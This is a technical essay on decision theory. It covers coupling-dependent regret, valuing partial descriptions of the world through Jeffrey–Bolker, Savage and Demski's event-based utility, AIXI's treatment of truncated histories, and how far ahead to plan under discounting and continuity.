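The owner who hates to see the rejected ticket win now chooses between two tickets that each pay 10 with probability ½. Regret here is the amount by which the rejected ticket's payment exceeds the chosen one's, or 0 if it doesn't.

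| Coupling | Chance that only the rejected ticket wins | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both win or both lose | 0 | 0 |
| Separate, independent tosses | ¼ | 2.5 |
| Exactly one wins | ½ | 5 |

The coupling also affects how much someone could earn by seeing p in advance, which is 5 in the first row, 7.5 in the second and 10 in the third. An upper bound from an information relaxation can therefore be loose just because of how g is written.

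A different amount of regret doesn't always lead to a different choice. If regret is the best available payment minus the payment received, its average for any move is

E[regret] = E[best payment] − E[payment received]

The first term on the right depends on the coupling but is the same for every move. So the move with the lowest expected regret always has the highest expected payment.

This no longer holds if the penalty for regret grows faster than the regret itself. Suppose ticket A pays 10 with probability 0.5 and ticket B pays 6 with probability 0.8. The owner scores a choice as the payment minus one tenth of the squared regret.

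| Model | Score for A | Score for B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays if p < 0.5, B pays if p < 0.8 | 3.92 | 4.00 | B |
| A pays if p ≥ 0.5, B pays if p < 0.8 | 3.20 | 2.32 | A |

In the first model, choosing B leads to a regret of 4 half the time, for an average penalty of 0.8. In the second, it leads to a regret of 10 when A wins and B pays nothing, which happens a fifth of the time, and the average penalty rises to 2.48. Each ticket on its own is the same in both models, but the owner should now choose A.

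An easy test for this problem is to replace p with 1 − p for one of the moves, which leaves all its probabilities unchanged, and recalculate the scores. If any score changes, the utility depends on the coupling. If none does, the utility may still depend on some other feature of the coupling, so we should also check the utility function's inputs.

### Which utilities are safe

A utility that depends only on what actually happens is safe. If v is the utility of the next state, then

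∫₀¹ v(g(s, a, p)) dp = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

and the right-hand side doesn't mention g. By the earlier proof for PEGASUS, the same is true of utilities over whole histories when the policy has no foresight. Money, survival, the number of cans a robot collects and the square root of someone's final wealth are all safe in this sense.

A utility that compares the actual result with the result of another move b uses g twice with the same p. Its average is

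∫₀¹ w(g(s, a, p), g(s, b, p)) dp

which generally depends on the coupling. It is still safe if w is a sum of one term for each result. For instance, an owner who cares about the chosen ticket's payment minus the rejected ticket's payment, whether positive or negative, needs only the two averages. It is also safe if the rejected option is certain. The regret in Allais' example needed no coupling because the chooser had passed up a sure $2,400.

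Utilities other than regret can also need a coupling. Suppose a disease kills half of patients whether or not they take a drug. The drug may make no difference to anyone, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have survived. These two cases are equivalent to a doctor who only counts survivors, but a doctor who thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one would consider the drug worse in the second case. A trial that gives some patients the drug and others nothing can't distinguish the cases, because it only measures the two survival rates, which are the same in both.

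The doctor therefore needs some other reason to believe in a particular coupling, such as knowledge of how the drug works. The ticket owner only needs to know that both tickets depend on the same toss and that the choice of ticket doesn't affect the toss. In a computer game, we can restore the generator's number and try the other move, but we learn only about that program, not about whatever it simulates.

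If we have no reason to prefer a particular coupling, we can work out the range of possible scores. Suppose the chosen ticket wins with probability a and the rejected one with probability b. The probability that only the rejected ticket wins is between max(0, b − a) and min(b, 1 − a). With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, it is between 0 and 0.4, so if both tickets pay 10, the expected regret is between 0 and 4. If one move scores better than the others under every possible coupling, we can choose it without knowing which coupling is right.

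The owner may mind the other ticket winning only if they see it win. If someone tosses that ticket's coin in public whatever the owner chooses, the result is part of the actual history, and the utility function can depend on it as on any other chance event. The model must still specify how the two tosses are related, but now the owner can find out by watching both. If nobody tosses the coin for a rejected ticket, the owner never sees it win and has nothing to regret.

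## Giving a value to an unfinished or partial description of the world

We can leave the future unspecified and give a value to the world as it is now, instead of storing random numbers that settle the future. Once the owner has decided to hold, the world contains an unused ticket and an untossed coin. If the utility function accepts such a description, it can score "hold" straight away.

### Partial world states

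A partial world state fixes some facts and leaves others open. We can represent it as the set of its completions, the full histories or worlds that agree with it. For example, "ticket held, coin not yet tossed" is the set containing (hold, heads) and (hold, tails). Learning more removes completions, and a description with none left is contradictory.

The facts a description leaves open can be about the past or present as well as the future. For example, "Ticket held, coin under the cup" leaves the same two results possible, although the coin has already landed.

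### Four rules for valuing the same fragment

We again treat payments as utilities.

| Rule | What it requires | Value of "ticket held, coin not yet tossed" |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average over the completions | A probability for each completion | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 |
| Worst completion | A list of the completions | 0 |
| Fixed default continuation | One assumed future, here "the coin lands heads" | 10 |
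| Utility given directly to the fragment | A number for the fragment, here the 3 that the owner paid for the ticket | 3 |

With an offer of 4, the owner holds under the average and the heads default, and sells under the other two rules. With an offer of 6, the owner holds only under the heads default.

The average is the expected utility of the move. If the coin lands heads 99% of the time, the average rises to 9.9. The worst completion stays at 0, the default stays at 10, and the direct value changes only if the owner revises it.

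The worst-completion rule suits someone who has no probabilities, or who faces an opponent that picks the result. Its results depend heavily on which completions we list. For example, an owner who sells the ticket could lose the money on the way home, and one who keeps it could lose the ticket. If the list includes every disaster, nearly all fragments get the same lowest value, and the rule no longer helps us choose between them.

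"Nothing further happens" is a more common default than "the coin lands heads", and it makes the unused ticket worth 0. A program that values an unfinished game by the points scored so far uses this default. The default favours moves whose benefits come before their drawbacks. For example, someone who has borrowed 100 and not yet repaid it looks 100 richer.

A direct utility can be any number, but some numbers lead to a guaranteed loss. An owner who values the ticket at 12 would pay 11 for a ticket that pays at most 10. A value of 3 is within the possible range, but an owner who also values the opposite ticket, which pays 10 on tails, at 3 would sell the two tickets for 3.50 each and give up a certain 10 for 7. To avoid this, they must value the opposite ticket at 7, which amounts to believing that heads has a probability of 0.3.

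### Fragments that settle everything that matters

The description "Ticket sold for 4, coin not yet tossed" is also unfinished, but every completion is worth 4 to an owner who cares only about their own payment. The first three rules all give 4, and any other direct value would be a mistake. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* use the word "concern" for a description that settles everything a person ultimately cares about. A concern can leave much else to chance without being hard to value.

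Concerns also save a lot of storage. With 50 independent yes-or-no facts, there are 2⁵⁰ complete worlds, about 1.1 quadrillion, and a utility function on worlds may need a number for each. According to the same notes, if only 20 of the facts matter, 2²⁰ numbers are enough, or about a million. If each of those facts also adds to the total utility independently of the others, the decision-maker needs only 40 numbers.

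### Jeffrey's desirability

Richard Jeffrey built a whole decision theory on the averaging rule. In his theory, people have both beliefs and desires about propositions, which are descriptions that may be true or false. A move is a proposition that the decision-maker can make true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his formula for the desirability of a proposition p as

Des(p) = Σᵢ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

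where the pᵢ are ways for p to be true. No two of them can be true together, and between them they cover every way for p to be true. They don't have to be complete worlds. "The coin lands heads" can be one of them, with a desirability that we calculate by splitting it in turn.

This only makes sense if the value doesn't depend on how finely we split the description into cases. To check, suppose the payment for heads could arrive today, which is worth 12, or next month, which is worth 7.

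| Way for "ticket held" to be true | Probability given "ticket held" | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, payment today | 0.3 | 12 |
| Heads, payment next month | 0.2 | 7 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 0 |

Over all three rows, holding is worth 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. We get the same value if we value heads first. Given heads, the payment arrives today with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so heads is worth 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 7 = 10. Holding is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

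The two answers always agree. If we split pᵢ into finer cases pᵢⱼ, then

P(pᵢⱼ | p) = P(pᵢ | p) · P(pᵢⱼ | pᵢ)

so averaging in two stages gives each fine case the same weight as averaging in one.

The weights must be probabilities conditional on p. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a picnic will be in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park. For illustration, suppose these have values 8, 4 and 0 and probabilities 0.09, 0.01 and 0.9. Learning that the picnic will be in Alder or Buckeye should please you, because it will then almost certainly be in Alder. Jeffrey's formula gives (0.09 × 8 + 0.01 × 4)/0.1 = 7.6. Without dividing by 0.1, the probability of Alder or Buckeye, we would get 0.76, and good news would have a low value just because it was unlikely.

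Like an averaged reward, the desirability of a fragment depends on beliefs as well as values. The notes describe someone with two basic desires, to be free of pain and to be admired. Being in pain is worth 1 with admiration and −5 without it. If this person thinks that people in pain are admired half the time, being in pain has a desirability of −2. If they think people in pain are admired 90% of the time, it is 0.4.

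Jeffrey's formula works even when the move can influence the states, because its weights are conditional on the move. The manager deciding whether to recommend her employee can keep the simple states "promoted" and "not promoted" and still get the right scores.

This convenience has a drawback, because a conditional probability also reflects what a move is evidence for. Suppose a gene makes people enjoy chess and also causes heart disease. Deciding to play would be evidence that you have the gene, so the formula may lower the score for playing, although refusing wouldn't protect your heart. Causal decision theorists therefore weight the results by what the move would cause instead of what it indicates.

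### What preferences between fragments reveal

The mathematician Ethan Bolker found conditions under which someone's preferences between propositions fit Jeffrey's formula. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous. Two further axioms concern propositions that can't be true together.

Under *Averaging*, "A or B" is never better than both A and B, and never worse than both. Averaging is weaker than Independence and doesn't directly conflict with the choices in Allais' example.

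*Impartiality* is an axiom about a test for equal probability. Suppose A and B are each worth 2 and C is worth 10. If "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C", then A and B must be equally likely, because the more likely one would pull the average down further. The axiom requires the test to give the same result for every C that isn't worth 2. The Encyclopedia reports that Jeffrey admitted "the axiom is there because we need it".

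Bolker's theorem also assumes that every proposition can be split into finer ones, for example according to how an extra coin lands. Every description therefore leaves something open, so there are no complete worlds. But nobody has to rank the impossible acts that caused trouble for Savage, such as guaranteeing someone a treat that is decided by a fair toss.

The theorem doesn't pin down the probabilities. Measure desirability from the owner's present position, so that heads is worth 5, tails is worth −5, and each has probability ½. For a small constant c, define

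P′(X) = P(X) · (1 + c·Des(X))

Des′(X) = Des(X) / (1 + c·Des(X))

With c = 0.1, heads has probability 0.75 and desirability 3.33, while tails has probability 0.25 and desirability −10. The new numbers also satisfy Jeffrey's formula, and the ranking of propositions is unchanged because Des′ rises whenever Des does. The owner's preferences are therefore consistent both with thinking the coin is fair and with thinking heads is three times as likely as tails. This transformation requires 1 + c·Des(X) to be positive for every X, so it fails when desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

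Jeffrey's theory does not deliver unique probabilities. According to the Encyclopedia, this may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored it, since they usually want to infer beliefs from choices. The philosopher James Joyce thinks the theory is right not to deliver them and suggests adding separate axioms about belief. Someone who already has probabilities and only wants to score a move can use the formula either way.

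### Savage's small worlds

In Savage's small worlds, each state groups many finer states, and each outcome is a partial description. In his omelet example, the outcome "six-egg omelet" leaves out who will eat it and whether they will enjoy it. The cook who gives it a utility of 10 is valuing a partial description directly, and the acts might rank differently in a more detailed table.

The Encyclopedia discusses someone who is buying lemonade or cocoa for the weekend and likes lemonade better in hot weather. We can add a third option, in which a friend brings whichever drink suits the weather. Suppose hot and cold weather are equally likely, and a coarse table lists two outcomes, "drink lemonade", worth 6, and "drink cocoa", worth 5.

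| Act | Coarse score | Value if hot | Value if cold | Finer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy lemonade | 6 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Buy cocoa | 5 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Let the friend choose | 5.5 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

The coarse scores for the first two acts are exact, because 6 and 5 are the average values of the drinks over both kinds of weather. But the friend brings lemonade only in hot weather, when lemonade is worth 10. The coarse table leaves this out, so it ranks the best act second.

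We can give a coarse outcome a single value if the missing details have the same probabilities whichever act leads to it, so that P(detail | outcome, act) is the same for every act that can produce the outcome. We can then average over the details once and use the result for all of these acts. Otherwise we have to add the weather to the outcome or use separate values for "lemonade that I bought" and "lemonade that my friend brought", which Jeffrey's formula would give us.

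Savage's theory takes the second approach. His axioms require that an outcome's value not depend on the state in which it occurs, so the Encyclopedia concludes that outcomes must be specific in every way that matters. "Lemonade in hot weather" may still be too vague if the buyer would rather share it with someone who loves lemonade.

We can't check a small world completely without constructing the finer one we wanted to avoid, but we can test, one at a time, the distinctions that seem most likely to change the best act. If adding a distinction changes every act's score by less than half the gap between the top two scores, the best act stays the same.

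### Demski's case for valuing events

Most of the methods so far start with utilities for complete histories and derive the value of a fragment from them. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski argues that a rational decision-maker doesn't need utilities for complete worlds at all. He attacks a view he calls reductive utility, which has these parts:

- A world is a complete physical configuration of the universe.
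- Preferences come from a function that assigns a number to each world.
- A computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy.

One objection is that people care about things like beauty and consciousness, while the description of a world might list only the positions of particles. The utility function would then need a way to detect beauty from those positions. The view also leaves no room for uncertainty about what is valuable once all the physical facts are known, unless those facts include the answer.

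Demski's other main objection is to the third part. A computer can read only finitely many facts about an infinite world before it gives an answer, so the view rules out preferences about whether something ever happens, such as whether anyone ever pushes a button.

He proposes starting with events, which are things the decision-maker can think about, and using the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms. Events combine through "and", "or" and "not", but they don't have to be sets of worlds. A world would be an event so specific that no detail could be added, and there may be no such event. Tables and chairs then have the same standing as quarks, because the decision-maker infers both from experience.

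The usual approach defines the utility of worlds first, then averages it to get the expected utility of an event. Demski instead takes the values of events as basic and requires them to be consistent with each other. The value of "ticket held" must still equal the average of its values with heads and with tails, but neither is defined in terms of the other. The decision-maker only has to keep these estimates consistent as new information arrives. Demski finds it easier to believe that people have expectations about propositions than that they have a utility function, although he doesn't claim that real people obey the axioms.

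He would ultimately replace the axioms with a weaker requirement from logical induction, a theory that lets a reasoner be uncertain about mathematical facts. Under this requirement, the estimates may change in any way that an opponent can't too easily exploit with a series of bets.

### Kosoy's reply

Vanessa Kosoy, who also researches the theory of rational agents, agrees in a review of Demski's post that tying preferences to microscopic physics is a real problem, because a person's values shouldn't become undefined whenever physicists revise their theories. But she thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offers at most a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language for stating propositions, explain how observations change their desirability, and prove that the resulting theory gives useful guidance.

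She also denies that we must abandon utility functions. We can define utility on a coarse description that mentions people and tables, and treat particle physics as a more detailed model of how those things behave. Her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps a utility function but replaces ordinary expectations with ones that allow for uncertainty without exact probabilities. She acknowledges that the theory has drawbacks.

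Demski doubts that people attach their values to a single coarse description of the world. Someone may think about a problem first in terms of classical economics and then in a hippie's terms, and may never finish reconciling the two. Kosoy answers that this is a fact about how human preferences change and that we should study it as such, but that a theory of rational preference need not accommodate it.

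Kosoy doubts that we need utilities that no computer can calculate, but she gives an example in which valuing events doesn't avoid them. In the example, someone runs a randomly chosen computer program and pushes a button at step n if the program finishes at that step. Any finite number of steps is easy to simulate. But the probability that the button is ever pushed is the probability that a random program eventually finishes, which provably no program can calculate. Someone who cares whether the button is ever pushed therefore can't calculate the value of even the starting position.

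I think this example shows that the values of events are not always easier to calculate than the values of worlds. It is a weaker objection to the version based on logical induction, which requires only estimates that are hard to exploit. In a finite problem such as the ticket, the two sides assign the same numbers to every fragment, so the dispute doesn't affect which move to choose.

### Universal agents and histories that stop

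AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every environment a certain broad class of programs could generate and gives simpler ones more weight. It cannot avoid unfinished histories, because some of these programs output the first few observations and then nothing more, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study what value such an agent should give to an unfinished history in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

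Let ν(x) be the probability that the history begins with x. Ordinarily, this equals the total probability of all the ways to continue x by one step. If some programs may stop, the total can be smaller, and the missing probability is

L(x) = ν(x) − Σ ν(xa)

where the sum runs over every possible next symbol a. In one of their examples, a predictor of zeros and ones gives probability ¼ to a sequence that begins with 0 and ¼ to one that begins with 1. The missing probability at the start is ½. After the first digit, this predictor loses no more.

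*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a formal way to make a defective distribution sum to 1 by assigning the missing probability to an extra symbol outside the usual alphabet. The method does not specify what this symbol means or what value it should have.

On the usual reading, the history ends because the agent dies, and L(x) is the chance that it dies after x. The agent then needs a utility for each finite history, and it takes an ordinary average over finite and infinite histories. If it maximises discounted rewards, the natural utility of a truncated history is the total so far, which is the "nothing further happens" default. Martin, Everitt and Hutter showed that death is then equivalent to entering a state in which every later reward is 0.

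**Ignorance.** On the other reading, the program has merely failed to predict what comes next. The agent considers every probability distribution that divides the missing probability among the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter examine an agent that evaluates each policy by the least favourable of these distributions, so it gives a truncated history the value of its worst completion. The resulting average is a Choquet integral, which generalizes the expected value to non-additive probabilities.

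When rewards can be 0 but not negative, the two readings agree for an agent that adds up discounted rewards, because the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 at every later step and so leaves the total so far unchanged.

They can disagree when 0 isn't a possible reward. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call perilous, the agent chooses between a safe move with a reward of 1 and a risky move with a reward of 2. Each risky move has a ½ chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by ½, the second by ¼, and so on. Always choosing the safe move is worth ½ + ¼ + … = 1.

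Let V be the value of always taking the risk. If the history continues, the first reward adds 2 × ½ = 1, and the future is worth ½V because everything in it arrives one step later. If stopping means death, the other half of the cases add nothing:

V = ½ × (1 + ½V) + ½ × 0, so V = 2/3

If stopping means ignorance, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 1 in total:

V = ½ × (1 + ½V) + ½ × 1, so V = 4/3

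Wyeth and Hutter note only that the second value is higher, but with these numbers the choice also reverses. An agent that fears death plays safe, while one that assumes the worst about an unknown future takes the risk, because even the worst future in this environment is better than none.

Negative rewards have the opposite effect. Suppose every reward is −1, with the same discounting. An endless history is worth −1, while one that stops at once is worth 0 under the death reading. Martin and colleagues found that agents with only negative rewards may seek death for this reason. Under the ignorance reading, the agent assumes that the penalties continue, so stopping at once is also worth −1 and it gains nothing by stopping.

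The ignorance reading also has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate a non-negative utility function from below, by printing rising estimates that approach the true value, another program can do the same for the worst-case value of the best policy. As the hypotheses run longer, some that seemed to have stopped produce more predictions. This moves probability from a short history to a longer one, which has fewer possible completions, so its worst completion is at least as good. Under the death reading, the extra steps may bring negative rewards, so the estimates can fall.

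We can also treat the missing probability in other ways. Suppose hypotheses with a total weight of 0.4 predict that the ticket's coin lands heads, another 0.4 predict tails, and the remaining 0.2 stop before the toss. The first two groups contribute 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.

| Treatment of the remaining 0.2 | Value of holding |
|---|---|
| The world ends, and an unused ticket is worth 3 | 4.6 |
| The world ends, and an unused ticket is worth 0 | 4 |
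| The result is unknown, and we assume the worst | 4 |
| Ignore these hypotheses and rescale the others to total 1 | 5 |

If offered 4.50, the owner would hold in the first and last rows and sell in the other two. The last row follows a proposal by Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction AIXI uses. The first row shows why the death reading allows more utility functions. It can give an ending any value, whereas the worst-case rule allows only the value of the worst continuation.

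Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth likewise writes that the death interpretation lacks sufficient justification. The paper also states that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and it suggests looking for a well-founded way to rescale the probabilities instead.

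I find the death reading hard to defend as a general rule, because a program may stop producing predictions for reasons unrelated to the agent's survival. In an ordinary decision problem, the modeller can avoid the question by listing "the toss never happens" as an outcome with its own probability and utility. AIXI can't do the same for every hypothesis, because no algorithm can determine which of its programs will stop.

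## Choosing how far ahead to look

Many decision problems have no last step, and others have one too far away to reach by calculation. The decision-maker then has to stop calculating at some step H and do without an exact value for the rest. With discounted rewards, we can work out in advance how large the resulting error could be.

### How much the ignored future can be worth

Suppose no reward exceeds Rmax in size, and we count only the first H rewards. The first reward we ignore has a weight of γᴴ, the next has a weight of γᴴ⁺¹, and so on. Together they can add or subtract at most

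γᴴRmax + γᴴ⁺¹Rmax + … = γᴴRmax(1 + γ + γ² + …) = γᴴ · Rmax/(1 − γ)

This bound holds for every history, so no policy's expected return changes by more than the bound. The value of the best policy therefore doesn't either.

Let γ be 0.95 and Rmax be 1, and suppose we can tolerate an error of 0.05. Since 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, we need 20 × 0.95ᴴ ≤ 0.05, or 0.95ᴴ ≤ 0.0025. Taking logarithms gives H ≥ log 0.0025 / log 0.95 ≈ 116.8, so we have to look at least 117 steps ahead.

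| Discount factor γ | Steps needed for an error of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 51 |
| 0.95 | 117 |
| 0.99 | 757 |

The tolerance matters much less than the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, halving the tolerated error adds only 14 steps.

*A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) uses a simpler formula that slightly overestimates H. We divide the largest possible return by the tolerated error, take the natural logarithm, multiply by 1/(1 − γ) and round up. In our example this gives 120 steps. We can use either formula to decide where to cut off the stored scenarios in PEGASUS.

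Whether planning 117 steps ahead is practical depends on the method. Backward induction for the can-collecting robot needs five action values per step, or 585 in all. A tree with two moves and a coin toss at each step has 4¹¹⁷ histories, a number with 71 digits. Even if a method samples only some of the branches, the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially with the horizon H. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) proves a much better guarantee for a planning method in problems with continuous states, with the number of samples growing roughly as the seventh power of H. Even so, raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the horizon about five times longer, which multiplies the number of samples by about 5⁷, or 78,125, if nothing else changes.

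### When a cut-off is safe for choosing a move

To choose between two moves, we only need to know which is better. Each estimated value can be off by at most the bound, so the cut-off doesn't change our choice if the two estimates differ by more than twice the bound.

After 117 steps, the error bound in our example is just under 0.05. If the estimates are 3.20 and 3.05, the first move is worth at least 3.15 and the second at most 3.10, so the first is better. If the estimates are 3.20 and 3.15, the second could still be better.

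A large difference settles the choice much sooner. After 60 steps the bound is 0.92, so a difference of 2 is enough because it exceeds twice the bound, 1.84. A decision-maker can start with a short horizon and extend it until the difference passes this threshold. If the moves are equally good, it never will, but choosing the move with the higher estimate loses at most twice the bound, so the decision-maker can stop once that loss would be negligible. *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020) sets H this way. If twice the bound is at most ε, a move within ε of the best in the shortened problem is within 2ε of the best in the full one.

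When rewards can't be negative, ignoring those beyond the horizon can only make an estimate too low. If two options' estimates differ by more than the bound on this error, the option with the higher estimate is therefore better.

### Putting an estimate at the cut-off

Instead of ignoring the future after H steps, we can estimate its value. The score of a history is then

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴ · V̂(state after H steps)

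where V̂ is the estimate. It might come from experience, from simulating a simple policy, or from one of the rules for valuing an unfinished description. If V̂ is never wrong by more than ε, the error in the score is at most γᴴε. In our example, estimates within 2 of the truth reduce the required horizon from 117 steps to 72, and estimates within 0.5 reduce it to 45.

Ignoring the future means setting V̂ to 0. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) notes that ε can then be as large as Rmax/(1 − γ), which gives the earlier bound again. The same paper notes that looking H steps ahead reduces the difference between any two sets of estimates to at most γᴴ times its original size. This is why value iteration converges from any starting guess.

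Someone who replans after every move can lose up to 2γᴴε each time, for a discounted total of up to 2γᴴε/(1 − γ). *Plan Online, Learn Offline* gives a smaller bound, 2γᴴε/(1 − γᴴ), but it holds only for someone who carries out all H steps of a plan before making another. With γ = 0.95, ε = 2 and H = 72, the two bounds are about 2 and 0.1.

Looking further ahead also relies more on the model of what chance will do. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) includes errors in the model in its bound, and *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) writes out the term for them. Let δ be the most by which the model can misstate the probability of any set of next states. If rewards are between 0 and Rmax, and the estimates are between 0 and Rmax/(1 − γ), the error in the score of a plan is at most

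(1 − γᴴ) · M + γᴴ · ε, where M = γδRmax/(1 − γ)²

The guarantee is a weighted average of M and ε, and a longer horizon gives more weight to M. Suppose γ is 0.95, Rmax is 1 and ε is 2. If δ is 0.001, M is 0.38, which is less than ε, so looking further ahead improves the guarantee. If δ is 0.01, M rises to 3.8 and looking further ahead makes it worse.

### The horizon effect

A shopkeeper has a bill of 10 due tomorrow. Each day, they can pay a fee of 1 to delay it another day. With γ = 0.95, letting the bill fall due is worth −9.5. Paying one fee and then the bill is worth −1 − 0.9025 × 10 ≈ −10.03, so the delay isn't worth the fee.

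A program that considers only today and tomorrow values the delay at −1 and pays the fee. The next day it faces the same choice and pays again. If it continues forever, the fees total 20.

A chess program that is about to lose its queen may give up one pawn after another, because each sacrifice pushes the loss of the queen beyond the last move the program examines. Game programmers call this the horizon effect.

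Looking a few more days ahead doesn't help the shopkeeper, because the program plans to pay more fees until the bill falls beyond the days it considers. It has to look 14 days ahead before the fees it would need, worth 9.73, cost more than the bill. The decision rule would have given a warning, because with rewards of up to 10 in size, the bound after two steps is 180.5, while the estimates differ by only 8.5.

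A good estimate of the value at the cut-off solves the problem with the short horizon. If the program values a bill due on the third day at −10, it correctly scores the delay at −10.03. A rough estimate may not be enough. If the program values the bill at −5, the delay scores about −5.51 and still looks better than −9.5. Chess programs often also vary the search depth, searching further when the position is unsettled, such as during a series of captures.

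### Goals that no cut-off can settle

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes someone who can push a button on any day. The utility is 10 if they ever push it and −10 if they never do. Both utilities remain possible until they push the button, even after a thousand days, and the push makes the utility certain. With discounted rewards, by contrast, every further step narrows the range of possible utilities.

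de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, makes the idea of narrowing the range precise. His definition of a computable utility requires two functions that a computer can calculate from the beginning of a history. One gives a lower bound on the utility and the other gives an upper bound, and the two must close in on the true value as the beginning gets longer. For the button, the best possible bounds stay at −10 and 10 for as long as nobody pushes it.

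This also limits what a learner can achieve by trial and error. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) study goals such as "eventually reach the goal" and "always stay upright". They prove that a learner in an unknown environment can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after finitely many trials only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the goal has been met.

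In an example based on theirs, a learner has two moves. One reaches the goal with probability p on each attempt, and the other leads to a permanent trap with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. If p is one in a million, 1,000 attempts have a 99.9% chance of revealing nothing about which move is which. If the learner wants to reach the goal no matter how long it takes, the choice matters a lot, because repeating the right move succeeds with probability 1 and repeating the wrong one always fails. With γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, repeating the right move is worth only about 0.00002, so a wrong guess hardly matters.

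### Continuity and computation

Continuity makes a cut-off possible. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) defines a utility as continuous if, for every tolerance ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two histories with the same first H steps have utilities within ε of each other. Discounted rewards meet this condition because the utilities of two such histories differ by at most twice the truncation bound.

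A continuous utility can still depend on the past in complicated ways. For example, it can give a discounted reward for reaching a goal only if the path there avoided fire. Continuity is more restrictive when a goal is either met or missed. If the two possible utilities are 10 and −10, continuity with ε = 1 requires that some fixed number of steps always be enough to determine whether the goal is met. The utility for "push the button within 30 days" is therefore continuous, while the utility for "push the button eventually" is not.

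To use a cut-off, Yang and colleagues give each history the utility it would have if a fixed default continuation followed its first H steps. This changes no utility by more than ε, so the best policy for the shortened problem is at most 2ε worse than the best policy for the full one. If we find only a policy within ε of the best for the shortened problem, the total loss can be 3ε. (Their proof gives 2ε for this case, but the slip doesn't affect the theorem.)

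Any utility that a computer can calculate to every desired accuracy must be continuous. The argument has three steps:

1. To give an answer within ε, the program has to stop after reading finitely many steps of the history.
2. It gives the same answer for any other history that begins with those steps, so the two utilities are within 2ε of each other.
3. With finitely many possible moves and observations, one H works for every history. Otherwise there would be arbitrarily long beginnings on which the program hadn't yet stopped, and we could follow them to an infinite history on which it never stops.

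If nobody ever pushes the button, a program for the button would eventually have to output "about −10". It would then give the same output for a history in which somebody pushes the button the next day, when the correct output is 10.

Continuity isn't always enough when there are infinitely many possible observations, because the utility can then be unbounded. de Blanc considers a decision-maker who gives some probability to every computable environment and can calculate a positive lower bound on each probability. If the utility is computable and has no upper limit, its expected value is infinite or undefined, because infinitely many environments have utilities large enough to outweigh their tiny probabilities, and each adds at least 1 to the sum. He suggests that a bounded utility may be the simplest remedy.

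### Endless postponement

Wyeth and Hutter give an example with no best policy. Pushing a button for the first time at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, and never pushing it is worth 0. Waiting one more step is always better. For example, pushing at step 10 is worth 0.9, and pushing at step 11 is worth about 0.91. But someone who always waits never pushes the button and gets 0.

Continuity rules this out. The later the push, the longer a history agrees with the history of never pushing, so continuity would require the utilities of these histories to approach the utility of never pushing. In this example they approach 1, but never pushing is worth 0. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy always exists if the utility is continuous.

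Upper semicontinuity, which is half of continuity, is enough for this purpose, so some theorists propose requiring only that. It means that utility never drops suddenly in the limit. If the histories in a sequence agree with some history h for longer and longer, and their utilities approach a limit, then h must be worth at least that limit, and may be worth more.

| Pushing at step t | Never pushing | In the limit | Upper semicontinuous? |
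|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | Drops from 10 to −10 | No |
| 1 − 1/t | 0 | Drops from 1 to 0 | No |
| 1 − 1/t | 1 | No sudden change | Yes |
| −10 | 10 | Rises from −10 to 10 | Yes |

With finitely many moves and observations, an upper semicontinuous utility always has an optimal policy, but it may have no safe cut-off. In the last row, for example, the decision-maker wants nobody to ever push the button, and until someone does, the possible utilities range from −10 to 10.

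Upper semicontinuity doesn't stop anyone from postponing either. In the third row, never pushing is the best policy. The condition only ensures that never pushing is at least as good as the limit of pushing later and later. Discounting can give the decision-maker a reason to push sooner. If we discount the second row's payments by a factor of 0.95 per step, pushing at step t is worth 0.95ᵗ(1 − 1/t), which is highest at step 5, at about 0.62.

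### Whether real preferences are continuous

Someone may want a lost manuscript to turn up eventually and not care when. A continuous utility function can't represent this preference, because it must assign a sufficiently late discovery almost the same value as no discovery. Demski objects to requiring a computable utility because of preferences like this.

On his approach, the decision-maker only has to update the probability that the event will ever happen. Suppose they initially give a probability of 0.2 to never pushing the button, 0.4 to pushing it on the first day, 0.2 to the second, 0.1 to the third, and so on. Their expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. After one day without a push, the probability of never pushing rises to 1/3 and the expected utility falls to 3.33. The expected utility is 0 after two days and about −7.8 after five. None of these calculations requires a cut-off.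 The decision-maker should push the button immediately, because doing so is worth 10.

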